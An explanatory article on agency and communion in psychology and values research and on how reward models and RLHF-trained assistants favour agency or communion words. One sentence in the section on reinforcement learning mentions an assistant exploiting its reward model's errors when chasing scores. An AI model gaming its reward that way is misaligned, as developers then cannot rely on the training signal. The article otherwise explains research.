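# Agency and communion as dimensions of human value, and what they show about the preferences of language models

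## What are agency and communion, and how can a language model prefer one?

Psychologists sort human traits, motives and values along two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency concerns getting things done and standing as an individual, and communion concerns bonds with other people. Some researchers now apply these dimensions to the language models behind AI assistants. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models, which are programs that give a response a single score for how good it is. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" in one model and "freedom" in another.

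The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, a collection of judgements about which of two responses is better. The first model started as a copy of Google's language model Gemma 2, and the second as a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2. One pair of models and one question cannot establish much, and these two models also differ in size (two billion against three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). But Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models and found the same difference. Those built on Llama tended to favour agency words, and those built on Gemma tended to favour communion words.

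### The two dimensions in people

The psychologist David Bakan gave the two words their present sense in 1966, in *The Duality of Human Existence*. He defined agency as a living thing's existence as a separate individual, and communion as its belonging to "some larger organism", such as a family or a community. Agency included self-protection, self-assertion and the urge to master, but also isolation and aloneness, while communion included contact, openness and union. Christian and colleagues give more positive sample words: freedom, success and ability for agency, and love, support and friendship for communion.

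Other psychologists have made much the same distinction under other names, such as "competence" and "warmth" or "toughness" and "tenderness". Martin and Slepian (2017) group these pairs as the "Big Two". Locke (2018) describes agentic motives as those that lead people to stand out and get ahead, for example by showing superior skill or influence.

The distinction is easiest to see in the stories people tell about themselves. In *Themes of Agency and Communion in Significant Autobiographical Scenes* (McAdams, Hoffman and colleagues, 1996), more than 350 adults and students described important scenes from their lives. The researchers coded each account for four agentic themes (self-mastery, status, achievement or responsibility, and empowerment) and four communal ones (love or friendship, dialogue, care or help, and community). A story about passing a driving test on the fourth attempt is agentic,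 though it would be communal if the teller mainly remembered her father waiting outside the test centre every time. Many memories have both kinds of theme. People whose stories had more agentic themes tended to score higher on separate measures of achievement and power motivation, and those with more communal themes tended to score higher on intimacy motivation.

"Agency" has other senses in writing about AI. An "AI agent" is a model that acts on its own, usually through software tools. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, for example, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave models "free time" with a command line and web search and recorded what they did. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is anything that takes actions to earn a reward, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example. Neither sense bears on whether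 a model ranks "success" above "friendship". A model can lean towards agency in the psychological sense, or towards communion, whether or not it has tools or acts on its own.

Agency can also mean a user's freedom to make their own decisions without being steered. This meaning is easier to confuse with the value dimension, because "freedom" and "choice" both count as agency words. But a high score for "freedom" as a one-word answer is no evidence that an assistant trained on those scores would leave decisions to the user.

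### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3, which also includes other alphabets, bits of computer code and emoji. One word can have several tokens, because a capital letter or a leading space makes a different token. This is why "Freedom" appears twice among the three highest-scoring answers of the Llama-based reward model, just below "freedom".

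Given some text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives the probability that each token comes next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, with the logit in place of utility. Economists have to infer people's utility from their choices, but they can read a model's logits directly if its weights are public.

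Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6, so a value closer to zero means a more probable token. Log probabilities are convenient because the difference between two of them depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. A difference of about 0.69 always means that one token is twice as probable as the other, whether both are common or rare.

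These probabilities come first from pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the text as good or bad. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a purely pretrained model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common on the web. Such a model already treats some values as likelier answers than others. After a phrase like "the greatest thing in the world is", it gives some words higher probabilities only because they followed such phrases more often in the text.

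The next stage, instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of questions and requests with good responses, and only errors on the responses count. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris. Instruction tuning is much smaller than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training became the template for the field, used on the order of 10,000 examples.

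### From a language model to a reward model

Many things people want from a response, such as tact or the right amount of detail, are hard to define with rules but easier to recognise when comparing responses. So developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, have people or another AI system choose the better one, and train a reward model to predict those choices.

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model, usually an instruction-tuned one. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. Only this layer is new. The rest of the model starts as pretraining and instruction tuning left it, and preference training then adjusts it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human-annotated comparisons, the researchers started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion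 parameters. They also trained a newer kind of reward model, which writes a critique of the response before scoring it.

The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If a reward model gives response A the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

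Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, which rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The Llama-based reward model gave "freedom" 3.359 and lower-case "love" 2.281. Under the formula, this gap of 1.078 means a probability of about 0.75 that a judge would pick "freedom". The same model gave "LOVE" in capitals 3.250, which reduces the gap to 0.109 and the probability to about 0.53. Because capitalisation alone can change the result this much, a comparison between two words is a poor guide to what a model ranks highly, and long lists of words are a better one.

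In training, the developer already knows which response won, and the training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that result. If "freedom" had beaten "love" in the data, the penalty at these scores would be about 0.29. If "love" had won, it would be about 1.37, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. Preference training of a standard reward model consists only of repeating this over tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. The developer of the Love and Freedom pair added a further term that preserves the base model's ability to produce text, and Christian and colleagues think it conceivable that this preserved more of the base model's leanings than ordinary training would.

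Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score changes nothing. The zero point is arbitrary, and scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. Across the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied in 2025, the average token score ranged from about −30 to about 17. We therefore can't meaningfully compare the Gemma-based model's score of 4.562 for "LOVE" with the Llama-based model's score of 3.359 for "freedom", but we can compare each word's rank within its own model.

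*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the Bradley-Terry model does not treat human values as literally a single quantity. The score represents whatever the judges were reacting to in the responses they saw, and the data do not fully determine scores for responses unlike those. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are probably very different from them, since preference data mostly concern full replies to ordinary requests, so the 0.75 is an extrapolation. Where the comparisons do not determine a score, something else must, and the model's state before preference training is an obvious candidate.

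### From scores to a finished assistant

Users never talk to the reward model. It serves as a grader while a second model, the future assistant, learns by reinforcement learning. The assistant produces responses to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, an assistant that chases its scores without restraint ends up exploiting the grader's errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's starting point. With that penalty, the ideal end result has a simple form, which Christian and colleagues give as

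$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* to request *x*, before and after training, *r* is the reward model's score, β sets how strongly training follows the score, and *Z*<sub>x</sub> makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an assistant starts out three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and β is 1. The score gap of 1.078 multiplies the odds of "freedom" relative to "love" by *e* to the power 1.078, or about 2.9, which makes the two answers almost equally likely. The finished assistant therefore reflects both the model it started from and the reward model that graded it, each of which had its own pretraining.

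It is harder to say how much of a reward model's leaning survives in a commercial product. The InstructGPT recipe used instruction tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning once each, in that order. As of 2026, the leading developers train in many rounds, and much of their reinforcement learning uses automatic checks on mathematics and code as the reward. Some also merge several specialised models at the end. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes.

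### What "prefer" means

A reward model prefers "freedom" to "love" if it gives "freedom" the higher score, and a language model does so if it gives "freedom" the higher log probability. One model leans towards agency compared with another if it ranks agency words higher than the other does. The Llama-based reward model leans towards agency in this sense, even though it ranked "LOVE" fourth out of about 128,000 tokens. These preferences are patterns in numbers, and describing them doesn't imply that the model wants or experiences anything.

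Wang and colleagues define a preference more strictly, as a disposition to choose one thing over another, partly to avoid questions about consciousness and pleasure. A reward model doesn't meet this definition because it never chooses anything. In their experiment, 20 language models chose between two tasks and then carried out the one they chose. Buchanan and Foster require less, but they still require a choice, which can be a single output token, "A" or "B". Twelve models ranked the options in their investment problems fairly consistently, but the strength of the preference changed when the researchers moved an option within the menu or added a plainly worse third option.

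Scores and probabilities also reflect things unrelated to value. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overrate common tokens, and that the Gemma-based one scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although only "miracle" is a grammatical answer to the question. When they ranked tokens by the log probabilities of finished assistants instead, words like "The" and "A" rose to the top because so many sentences begin with them. A word may therefore rank high only because it is frequent. We can reasonably say that a model prefers communion only if many words of the same kind rise or fall together across many versions of the question.

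## How did two dimensions come to organise social psychology?

Bakan used the terms agency and communion in a 1966 book that he subtitled an essay on psychology and religion. The terms spread because researchers studying personality, motives and prejudice kept arriving at similar pairs of dimensions, usually under other names. By the 2000s psychologists could test whether these pairs were the same, and to a large extent they were. Psychologists still disagree about whether two dimensions are enough.

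### Personality, motives and stereotypes

In personality research, the two dimensions became the axes of a circle. To describe how people behave towards one another, the psychologist Jerry Wiggins used two axes at right angles, one running from submissive to dominant and the other from cold-hearted to nurturing. Each trait word has a place on the circle, which psychologists call the interpersonal circumplex. Most words lie between the axes, such as "domineering", which combines dominance with coldness. In 1991 Wiggins used Bakan's terms as common names for several such pairs of dimensions.

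Robert Hogan based his socioanalytic theory of the early 1980s on two motives. He argued that people need status, which brings power and control, and popularity, which brings acceptance and approval. Psychologists usually call them "getting ahead" and "getting along". These motives might also explain why the same two dimensions keep turning up, since everyone has to pursue their own goals and live in groups.

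The best-known version is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed in 2002. In this model, people judge a social group by its intentions (warmth) and by its ability to act on them (competence). Researchers test it by listing a dozen or more groups and asking participants how most people in the country see each one. Middle-class people usually come out as warm and competent and evoke pride, while homeless people come out as neither and evoke disgust. Many stereotypes are mixed. Elderly people seem warm but incompetent and evoke pity, and rich people seem competent but cold and evoke envy. Earlier work had mostly contrasted favoured ingroups with disliked outgroups, which did not easily account for pity or envy.

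The model also predicts where a group will fall. Groups with high status seem competent, and groups that compete with others over resources or values seem less warm. The findings hold in about 50 countries, according to *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by the proponents of five rival models of social judgement.

These pairs overlap but are not identical. Wiggins's vertical axis concerns dominance over other people, while Fiske's competence concerns ability. Neither covers the isolation that Bakan counted as part of agency.

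### Reducing many scales to two

Abele and Wojciszke (2007), in *Agency and Communion From the Perspective of Self Versus Others*, collected ratings of 300 trait words to test whether such pairs measure the same thing. Kłosowski, Baryła and Wojciszke (2022), in *Spontaneous Trait Inferences of Agentic and Communal Content*, report that the ratings covered agency and communion, individualism and collectivism, masculinity and femininity, competence and morality, and how much each trait served the interests of the person who had it or of the people around them.

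Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds scales that rise and fall together. If words that score high for communion also score high for morality and collectivism, one number per word can replace all three scores with little loss. The ratings of the 300 words reduced to two such numbers, called factors. Communion, collectivism, morality, femininity and other people's interests formed one factor, and agency, individualism, competence, masculinity and self-interest formed the other. The factors barely correlated, and whether a trait was good or bad did not explain them. The communion factor accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the ratings as the agency factor.

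This is good evidence that psychologists had been using many names for one distinction. It is weaker evidence that people judge one another on only two dimensions, because a factor analysis can find only dimensions that the scales measure. Nearly all of these scales came from theories that already proposed two dimensions. Nobody rated the traits for how religious, funny or left-wing they were, so no such factor could appear.

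In 1998 Wojciszke, Bazińska and Jaworski found that moral and agentic qualities explained 82% of the variance in people's attitudes towards those close to them. This often-quoted figure has a similar limit, because it concerns only how favourably people regard someone. Two people can be equally well liked and still differ in many ways that their friends would mention when describing them.

### Judging others and judging oneself

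In the ratings of self-interest, traits that served their owner tended to be agentic, and traits that served other people tended to be communal. Efficiency helps a person pursue any goal, but it helps other people only if that goal suits them. An efficient burglar, for example, does more harm than a clumsy one. Honesty and kindness benefit other people more directly.

From this Abele and Wojciszke developed the dual perspective model, which they outlined in 2007 and set out more fully in 2014. They predict that people give more weight to communion when judging others and to agency when judging themselves, and that communion is more important overall. The other studies in their 2007 paper fit these predictions. Participants considered agency more relevant and desirable for themselves, and communion more relevant and desirable for others. Agency also mattered more to them in a close friend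 than in an unrelated peer, entirely because they felt their own outcomes depended on the friend.

Most of the early tests used hypothetical situations. Abele, Bruckmüller and Wojciszke (2014), in *You Are So Kind – and I Am Kind and Smart*, used real conversations instead. They recruited 64 students and paired each with a stranger of the same gender for a five-minute chat. Each student then marked on ten-centimetre lines how assertive, self-confident, empathic and trustworthy their own behaviour and their partner's had been. The average ratings were:

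| | Agency | Communion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own behaviour | 6.17 | 6.06 |
| Partner's behaviour | 5.55 | 6.52 |

Students clearly rated their partners higher on communion than on agency. A friendly chat probably raises ratings of communion, but that can't explain why the same behaviour looked more agentic to the person doing it than to the person watching. The results for self-judgement are less clear. Students gave themselves more agency than their partners gave them, but almost as much communion as agency. In other studies, people often rate themselves higher on communion than on agency, perhaps because they know others will judge them on it.

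Rating how trustworthy someone was is also different from deciding how much trustworthiness matters in an overall judgement. Self-esteem is a better measure of how much traits matter, and several studies have found that self-esteem depends more on agentic than on communal traits. It is less certain that perspective is the cause. *Manipulated Taking the Agent Versus the Recipient Perspective*, a small meta-analysis of experiments that placed people in the agent's or the recipient's perspective, found that this did not seem to change how agency and communion relate to self-esteem.

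The general priority of communion has firmer support, including from experiments in which participants are not asked for a judgement. Kłosowski and colleagues had 60 students memorise strings of digits while reading sentences they believed were distractions. One sentence described a man at a market who returned the extra change he had been given. When later asked to recall the sentences, the students did much better on those about communal behaviour, averaging 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 4 scored by independent judges, compared with 0.86 for agentic ones. Across four experiments with 265 people, however, inferences about communion were stronger than those about agency only for positive traits such as honesty. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, that people look for communal information to find out who might harm them, because negative traits should then matter at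 least as much.

### Four facets

The different labels in earlier research partly reflect real differences in content. "Competent" and "assertive" are both agentic, but a person can be one without being the other. The same is true of "friendly" and "honest", which are both communal. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) therefore divides agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth and morality.

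They tested the division on 1,808 people in Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States, most of them in samples of university students. Participants rated themselves on 28 five-point scales, such as "very friendly" to "very unfriendly". Sixteen scales concerned agency and twelve communion. Native speakers translated each item, and others translated it back into English until the meanings matched. A two-factor model and a four-factor model both fitted the answers well across countries. The countries' scores on a standard index of individualism range from 20 for China to 91 for the United States, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of Western culture.

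Like the 2007 study, this one began with words that researchers in the tradition already used, so it shows that the two dimensions and four facets hold together in several languages, but not what else people might say about themselves. But the facets do predict different things. Self-esteem was more closely related to assertiveness than to competence, and it was related to morality but not to warmth. Assertiveness was related to agentic values such as power and achievement in all five countries where the researchers measured them, while in four of those countries the link between competence and agentic values was too weak to meet their criterion.

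### Is morality a dimension of its own?

Some psychologists think that treating morality as a facet of communion understates its importance. In 2007, Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto argued for three separate dimensions: morality, sociability and competence. On their account, sociability is about outward manner, while morality concerns deeper intentions. A charming swindler is sociable but immoral, so an average of the two would be a poor guide to whether to trust him.

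The evidence comes mainly from how people judge groups they belong to. People take more pride in their group's morality than in its competence or sociability, and they give morality the most weight when deciding whether to join a group or admit a newcomer. Experimenters can also vary the three qualities independently and measure the effect of each.

Sociability and morality usually go together, which is the case against separating them. Formanowicz, Bettinsoli and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Agency and Communion in Humanness Conceptualization*, had people rate 99 traits for sociability and morality, among other things. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86, so they shared about three quarters of their variance, and the researchers went back to using communion as a single measure. Research on the facets has also found that seeing someone as able or friendly matters about as much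 for a positive evaluation as seeing them as moral.

Both sides can be right about their own data. Across a whole vocabulary, most words for friendliness also imply morality, so combining the two in one dimension loses little information. But for a decision about trust, the cases where friendliness and morality differ are the ones that matter. Treating morality as part of communion seems reasonable for sorting words into two broad classes, as long as nobody takes a high communion score as a sign of honesty in particular.

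### Beliefs as a third dimension

Alex Koch and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2016, which was that most researchers find warmth and competence because those are the scales they give people. Koch's group first collected the social groups that people named most often, then asked participants how similar the groups were, without telling them what to compare. The researchers then used separate ratings of the same groups on a range of candidate dimensions to find which differences could explain the similarity judgements.

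Koch and colleagues found that people distinguish social groups by socioeconomic success, which they call agency, by beliefs, from conservative to progressive, and by communion. The other models did not include beliefs. They also found that communion largely follows from the other two dimensions, because people tend to see a group as trustworthy and likeable if it resembles them in success and beliefs. This would explain why raters in the United States, Germany, India and South Africa agreed more about which groups were successful or conservative than about which were communal. In a further experiment, participants transferred more money to members of groups they saw as similar to themselves.

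By then there were five competing models. Their proponents tried to resolve their differences through adversarial collaboration, in which rival researchers work together to establish what they agree on and what would settle the rest. The comparison below follows Abele, Ellemers and colleagues. It includes Vincent Yzerbyt's dimensional compensation model of how people compare two groups.

| Model | Usual subject of judgement | Dimensions | Which has priority | Correlation between dimensions |
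| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual perspective | Oneself and particular other people | Agency, communion | Communion for others, agency for oneself | Positive for others, near zero for oneself |
| Behavioural regulation (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto) | One's own group and its members | Morality, sociability, competence | Morality | Near zero |
| Dimensional compensation | Two groups compared | Competence, warmth | Usually competence | Negative |
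| Stereotype content | A dozen or more groups in society | Warmth, competence | Usually warmth | Near zero or positive, depending on the society |
| Agency-beliefs-communion (Koch and colleagues) | Forty or more groups in society | Agency, beliefs, communion | Agency and beliefs | Varies with the rater |

The collaborators settled on two main dimensions and gave them new, neutral names. "Vertical" covers agency and competence, with ability and assertiveness as facets, and "horizontal" covers communion and warmth, with friendliness and morality as facets. Beliefs become a third dimension in some contexts. The collaborators also found that which dimension has priority depends on how priority is measured. People process horizontal information faster and give it more weight, but vertical information can be more useful in practice.

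Much of the disagreement seems to come from the second column of the table. Someone meeting a stranger mainly needs to know whether the person is friendly and capable, but making sense of forty groups in a society takes more ways to tell them apart, such as politics. If so, no single number of dimensions is correct, and two has worked across the widest range of judgements. The collaborators left several disputes open until there are more data.

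### Evidence from dictionaries

Another way to avoid hand-picked scales is to start from a whole language. Researchers search a dictionary for every word that describes people, cut the list to a few hundred familiar ones, and ask participants how well each word describes them or someone they know. *Take 2 Personality Factors* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2018) combined eleven such studies, with 7,104 participants and 4,642 trait variables in total.

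When they extracted two factors from each study, they found much the same pair every time. One factor, which they call dynamism, ran from assured and enterprising to timid and passive. The other, affiliation, ran from considerate and patient to selfish and quarrelsome. A joint analysis of the 922 terms that occurred in at least two languages gave the same result. There were two factors each time only because they chose to extract two, but the similarity in content is strong evidence, because nobody chose these words with agency and communion in mind. Saucier (2003) found something comparable in descriptions of people with 372 nouns such as "idiot" and "hero", where structures with one or two factors were the most robust.

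De Raad and colleagues nevertheless describe the claim that the distinction is fundamental as "precarious". One reason is that traits, motives and values are different kinds of thing, which a shared label can hide. They also found that the two factors did not relate consistently to the Big Five, the five broad traits of mainstream personality research. In most languages dynamism was closest to extraversion, but in German it was closer to intellect. Emotional stability was sometimes associated with one factor and sometimes with the other. Nine of the eleven data sets came from Europe, and the other two were American English and Filipino. Other researchers had already extended the two factors to Chinese, Korean, Maasai and Senoufo, but in a study of Persian they appeared only when the researchers extracted more than two factors.

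The joint analysis also placed "sociable", "cheerful" and "communicative" under dynamism, although social psychologists treat "sociable" as a standard example of communion. It placed "hard-working", "disciplined" and "thorough" under affiliation, although hard work is a way of getting ahead. This is probably because Abele and Wojciszke's participants judged what a word means, while participants in dictionary studies judged which people it fits. Hard work may well be about achievement, but people who seem hard-working also tend to seem considerate and responsible. A list of agency words based on meaning could therefore differ noticeably from one based on which traits occur together in people.

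### Why independent dimensions correlate

Psychologists define agency and communion as independent, so knowing that someone is competent should not help predict whether they are kind. Ratings of the two often correlate anyway, for two main reasons, one of which makes the correlation more positive and the other more negative.

The halo effect makes the correlation positive. A good overall impression, which may come from something as irrelevant as beauty, raises ratings of everything else. Suppose that a person's agency *a* and communion *c* are independent and each have a variance of 1, and that a rater adds the same general impression *g* to both, so that the ratings become *a* + *g* and *c* + *g*. If *g* is unrelated to *a* and *c*, the correlation between the ratings is

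$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{1 + \operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

If *g* has a variance of 0.5, the ratings correlate at about 0.33, even though the underlying qualities are unrelated. The effect is weaker when people rate close friends than acquaintances, and it almost disappears when they rate themselves, perhaps because people rely less on a general impression when they have detailed knowledge.

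Compensation makes the correlation negative. When people compare two groups of different status, they tend to judge the higher-status group as more competent and the other as warmer, even when the experimenter invented both groups. In the same notation, the rater adds an amount *k* to one rating and subtracts it from the other, and the correlation becomes −Var(*k*)/(1 + Var(*k*)). Observers seem to compensate partly out of fairness, since each group then gets credit for something. Members of the lower-status group gain a positive identity, and members of the higher-status group avoid seeming arrogant. Compensation breaks down when the status difference seems illegitimate or the groups are in open conflict.

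If *g* and *k* have the same variance and a rater applies both, they cancel out and the correlation is zero. So a correlation near zero doesn't show that people judge the two dimensions independently. Koch and colleagues, for example, found a small average correlation between groups' agency and communion, but raters who considered themselves agentic saw successful groups as more communal, and raters who considered themselves non-agentic saw them as less communal.

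Abele and colleagues (2008) had 548 participants in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States rate 69 trait words, and the more agentic a word was, the less communal it tended to be. The 300 words of 2007 had shown little correlation between agency and communion. The difference may come from how the words were selected, because choosing words that clearly belong to one side leaves out those that are high or low on both. Participants also rated communal words as more pleasant, while agentic content was unrelated to pleasantness. A rater who generally likes pleasant words could therefore appear to favour communion, so Abele and colleagues proposed sets of agentic and communal words that are equally pleasant and equally common.

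## Are they dimensions of value or only of judgement?

Most of the evidence for the two dimensions is about how people judge themselves, strangers and social groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Someone can notice that a colleague is ambitious without valuing ambition, and can value honesty but lie often. So even if people judge one another by agency and communion, their values may not be organised along the same dimensions.

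In *Pursuit of communal values in an agentic manner*, Abele (2014) asked 201 people in Germany and 328 in Russia how well traits such as "efficient" and "helpful" described them, and how important values such as "power" and "loyalty" were to them. In both countries, a four-factor model that separated traits from values fitted clearly better than a two-factor model with one factor for everything agentic and another for everything communal. Two factors should have been enough if judgement and value shared the same two dimensions.

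The different question formats may explain some of this, but the correlations show the same pattern. Participants who saw themselves as communal usually valued communion too, with a correlation of 0.68 in Germany and 0.57 in Russia. The correlations for agency were only 0.39 and 0.30, so people's view of their own agency accounted for 15% of the variation in agentic values in Germany and 9% in Russia. Many people evidently think of themselves as capable without caring much about power or status.

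Abele took the values from a questionnaire designed to measure agency and communion, so the case for treating these as dimensions of value depends on how the questionnaire was developed.

### The Agentic and Communal Values scale

Paul Trapnell and Delroy Paulhus published the questionnaire in 2012. Psychologists already had many inventories of values and life goals, but none measured agency and communion directly. Trapnell and Paulhus began with four data sets, three existing and one new, in which people had rated a broad range of values or goals. This is a fairer test than a list of agentic and communal traits because other dimensions could also appear. They found an agentic and a communal higher-order factor (one that groups narrower factors together) in all four data sets, but in some the pair was only implicit, and a researcher who was not looking for it might have described the results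 differently.

They then developed a scale of 24 single-word values. Abele used twenty of them:

- **Agentic:** autonomy, competence, achievement, ambition, influence, power, status, wealth, recognition, superiority
- **Communal:** trust, honesty, harmony, civility, loyalty, politeness, compassion, altruism, forgiveness, equality

The other four are pleasure and excitement on the agentic side, and humility and tradition on the communal side. *Block: Personality* is a questionnaire that appears to use the same 24 values. It asks people to rate each one from 1 to 9 as a guiding principle in their lives and to spread their ratings out.

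Most of the values belonged clearly to one factor or the other. The main exceptions were competence and influence, which were agentic but also loaded noticeably on communion. Trapnell and Paulhus thought this might be because both words suggest conscientiousness and duty. Competence is an awkward exception because it is one of the standard names for the agentic dimension in research on judgement.

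Love and friendship are missing from the list, although they are typical communion words in the research on reward models. Trapnell and Paulhus note that many relationship values are ambiguous between the two dimensions. Having children, for example, can be a matter of prosperity or social standing as well as affection. They suggest that this ambiguity is why "mature love", "true friendship" and "sense of belonging" have never had a settled place in Schwartz's classification. The communal values on their list are mostly about treating other people decently, so someone could hold nearly all of them without having a close friend.

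### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the best-known theory of values in 1992. He derived ten basic values from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. The values form a circle, in which neighbouring values reflect similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction.

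| Value | Aim | Position on the two axes | Usual classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Agency |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Agency |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement | Agency |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Agency |
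| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Agency |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | Communion |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation | Communion |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation | Communion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Communion |
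| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Self-transcendence | Communion |

One axis of Schwartz's circle of values runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Agency and communion each take up half of the circle, and the line joining the middles of the two halves runs diagonally between these axes. Strack and Dobewall used this diagonal to analyse answers to the European Social Survey from 33 countries. They called its ends personal and social focus, and paired it with a second diagonal from growth to protection.

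Let *o* be how far a person favours openness over conservation, and *e* how far they favour self-enhancement over self-transcendence. If the two axes are at right angles, the person's positions on the diagonals are

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{o + e}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{growth} = \frac{o - e}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose one person has *o* = 3 and *e* = 1, and another has *o* = 1 and *e* = 3. Both have a personal focus of about 2.8, so they score the same on a measure of agency. But the first mainly wants independence and new experiences, while the second mainly wants success and power. Their growth scores do differ, at about 1.4 and −1.4.

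Researchers often add the values up into agentic and communal scores anyway. *Personal values and people's attitudes toward older adults* (2023) does this with answers to the World Values Survey. Its agentic score combines power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, and its communal score combines the other five values, including security. But the survey's security question is about living in secure surroundings. Schwartz and colleagues class an almost identical question as personal security, meaning concern for one's own safety, which is not obviously communal.

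### The two meanings of "freedom"

The research on reward models treats "freedom" as an agency word. In Schwartz's theory, freedom belongs to self-direction, on the openness axis, while power and achievement belong to self-enhancement. *Block: Personality* defines autonomy as being "free of others' control" and power as "control over others". Someone can want to be left alone without wanting to command anybody, and people who command others usually leave them less free. An agency category that includes words for both autonomy and power therefore mixes two motives.

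Even within self-direction, "freedom" has two meanings. Schwartz and colleagues divide self-direction into autonomy of thought, such as curiosity and creativity, and autonomy of action, such as choosing one's own goals. They could assign four of the five self-direction items in Schwartz's original survey to one or the other, but the survey defined the fifth, "freedom", as freedom of action and thought. In maps of how people's ratings relate to one another, drawn from hundreds of samples, the items about thought were closer to universalism and those about action were closer to stimulation. Freedom of thought is therefore close to the border with communion.

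The 2012 version of the theory also separates "success" from "ability". Achievement now means being successful in other people's eyes, and no longer includes competence. Schwartz and colleagues connect self-direction with mastery, which means becoming capable by one's own standards. On this view, "ability" is closer to "freedom" than to "success".

One study placed freedom outside agency. Aluja and García (2004), in *Relationships Between Big Five Personality Factors and Values*, asked 636 students at the University of Lleida in Spain to rate the importance of 30 nouns in their lives, from 1 to 5. A factor analysis produced three factors, which they called social power, order and benevolence. A word's loading measures how closely it follows a factor, and is close to zero if the two are unrelated. *Libertad* (freedom) had a loading of 0.41 on benevolence and 0.02 on social power. Friendship's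 loading on benevolence was only slightly higher, at 0.44.

The students may have been thinking of political liberty, which people can want for everyone, rather than of their own independence. The result is also weak, because the three factors together explained only 17% of the variation in ratings of freedom. Even so, the result makes the Llama-based reward model's high score for "freedom" poor evidence that the model favours power or status. Researchers would have to score "power" and "status" separately to find out whether it does.

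### Structures with more than two dimensions

The other nouns in the Spanish study did not reduce to agency and communion either. The power factor included prestige, fame, money and ambition, and the benevolence factor included honesty, solidarity and justice. A third factor, order, included neatness, responsibility, perseverance and perfectionism. Students who valued neatness also tended to value perseverance and perfectionism, which sound agentic because they help people reach their goals. Scores for order correlated with both benevolence (0.34) and power (0.28), so order does not belong clearly to either of the Big Two.

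Aluja and García wrote their list of nouns themselves for this study instead of taking it from a dictionary. In the final analysis, they kept only the 25 nouns that fitted the structure best. Different nouns might have produced different factors.

Saucier's *Isms Dimensions* started from dictionary words ending in "-ism". Four factors from earlier research with college students appeared again in a sample of the wider community. A fifth factor concerned egalitarianism and aversion to inequality. Isms are beliefs rather than values, but the two overlap. Equality, one of Trapnell and Paulhus's communal values, has its own dimension here.

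Schwartz and colleagues went further and divided the circle into 19 values. They tested the division on 6,059 people from ten countries and could distinguish all 19. They do not think any one number is correct, because the circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, and where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience. Researchers can use 19 values, ten, four or even two. Their example of a two-way split is growth and protection, not agency and communion.

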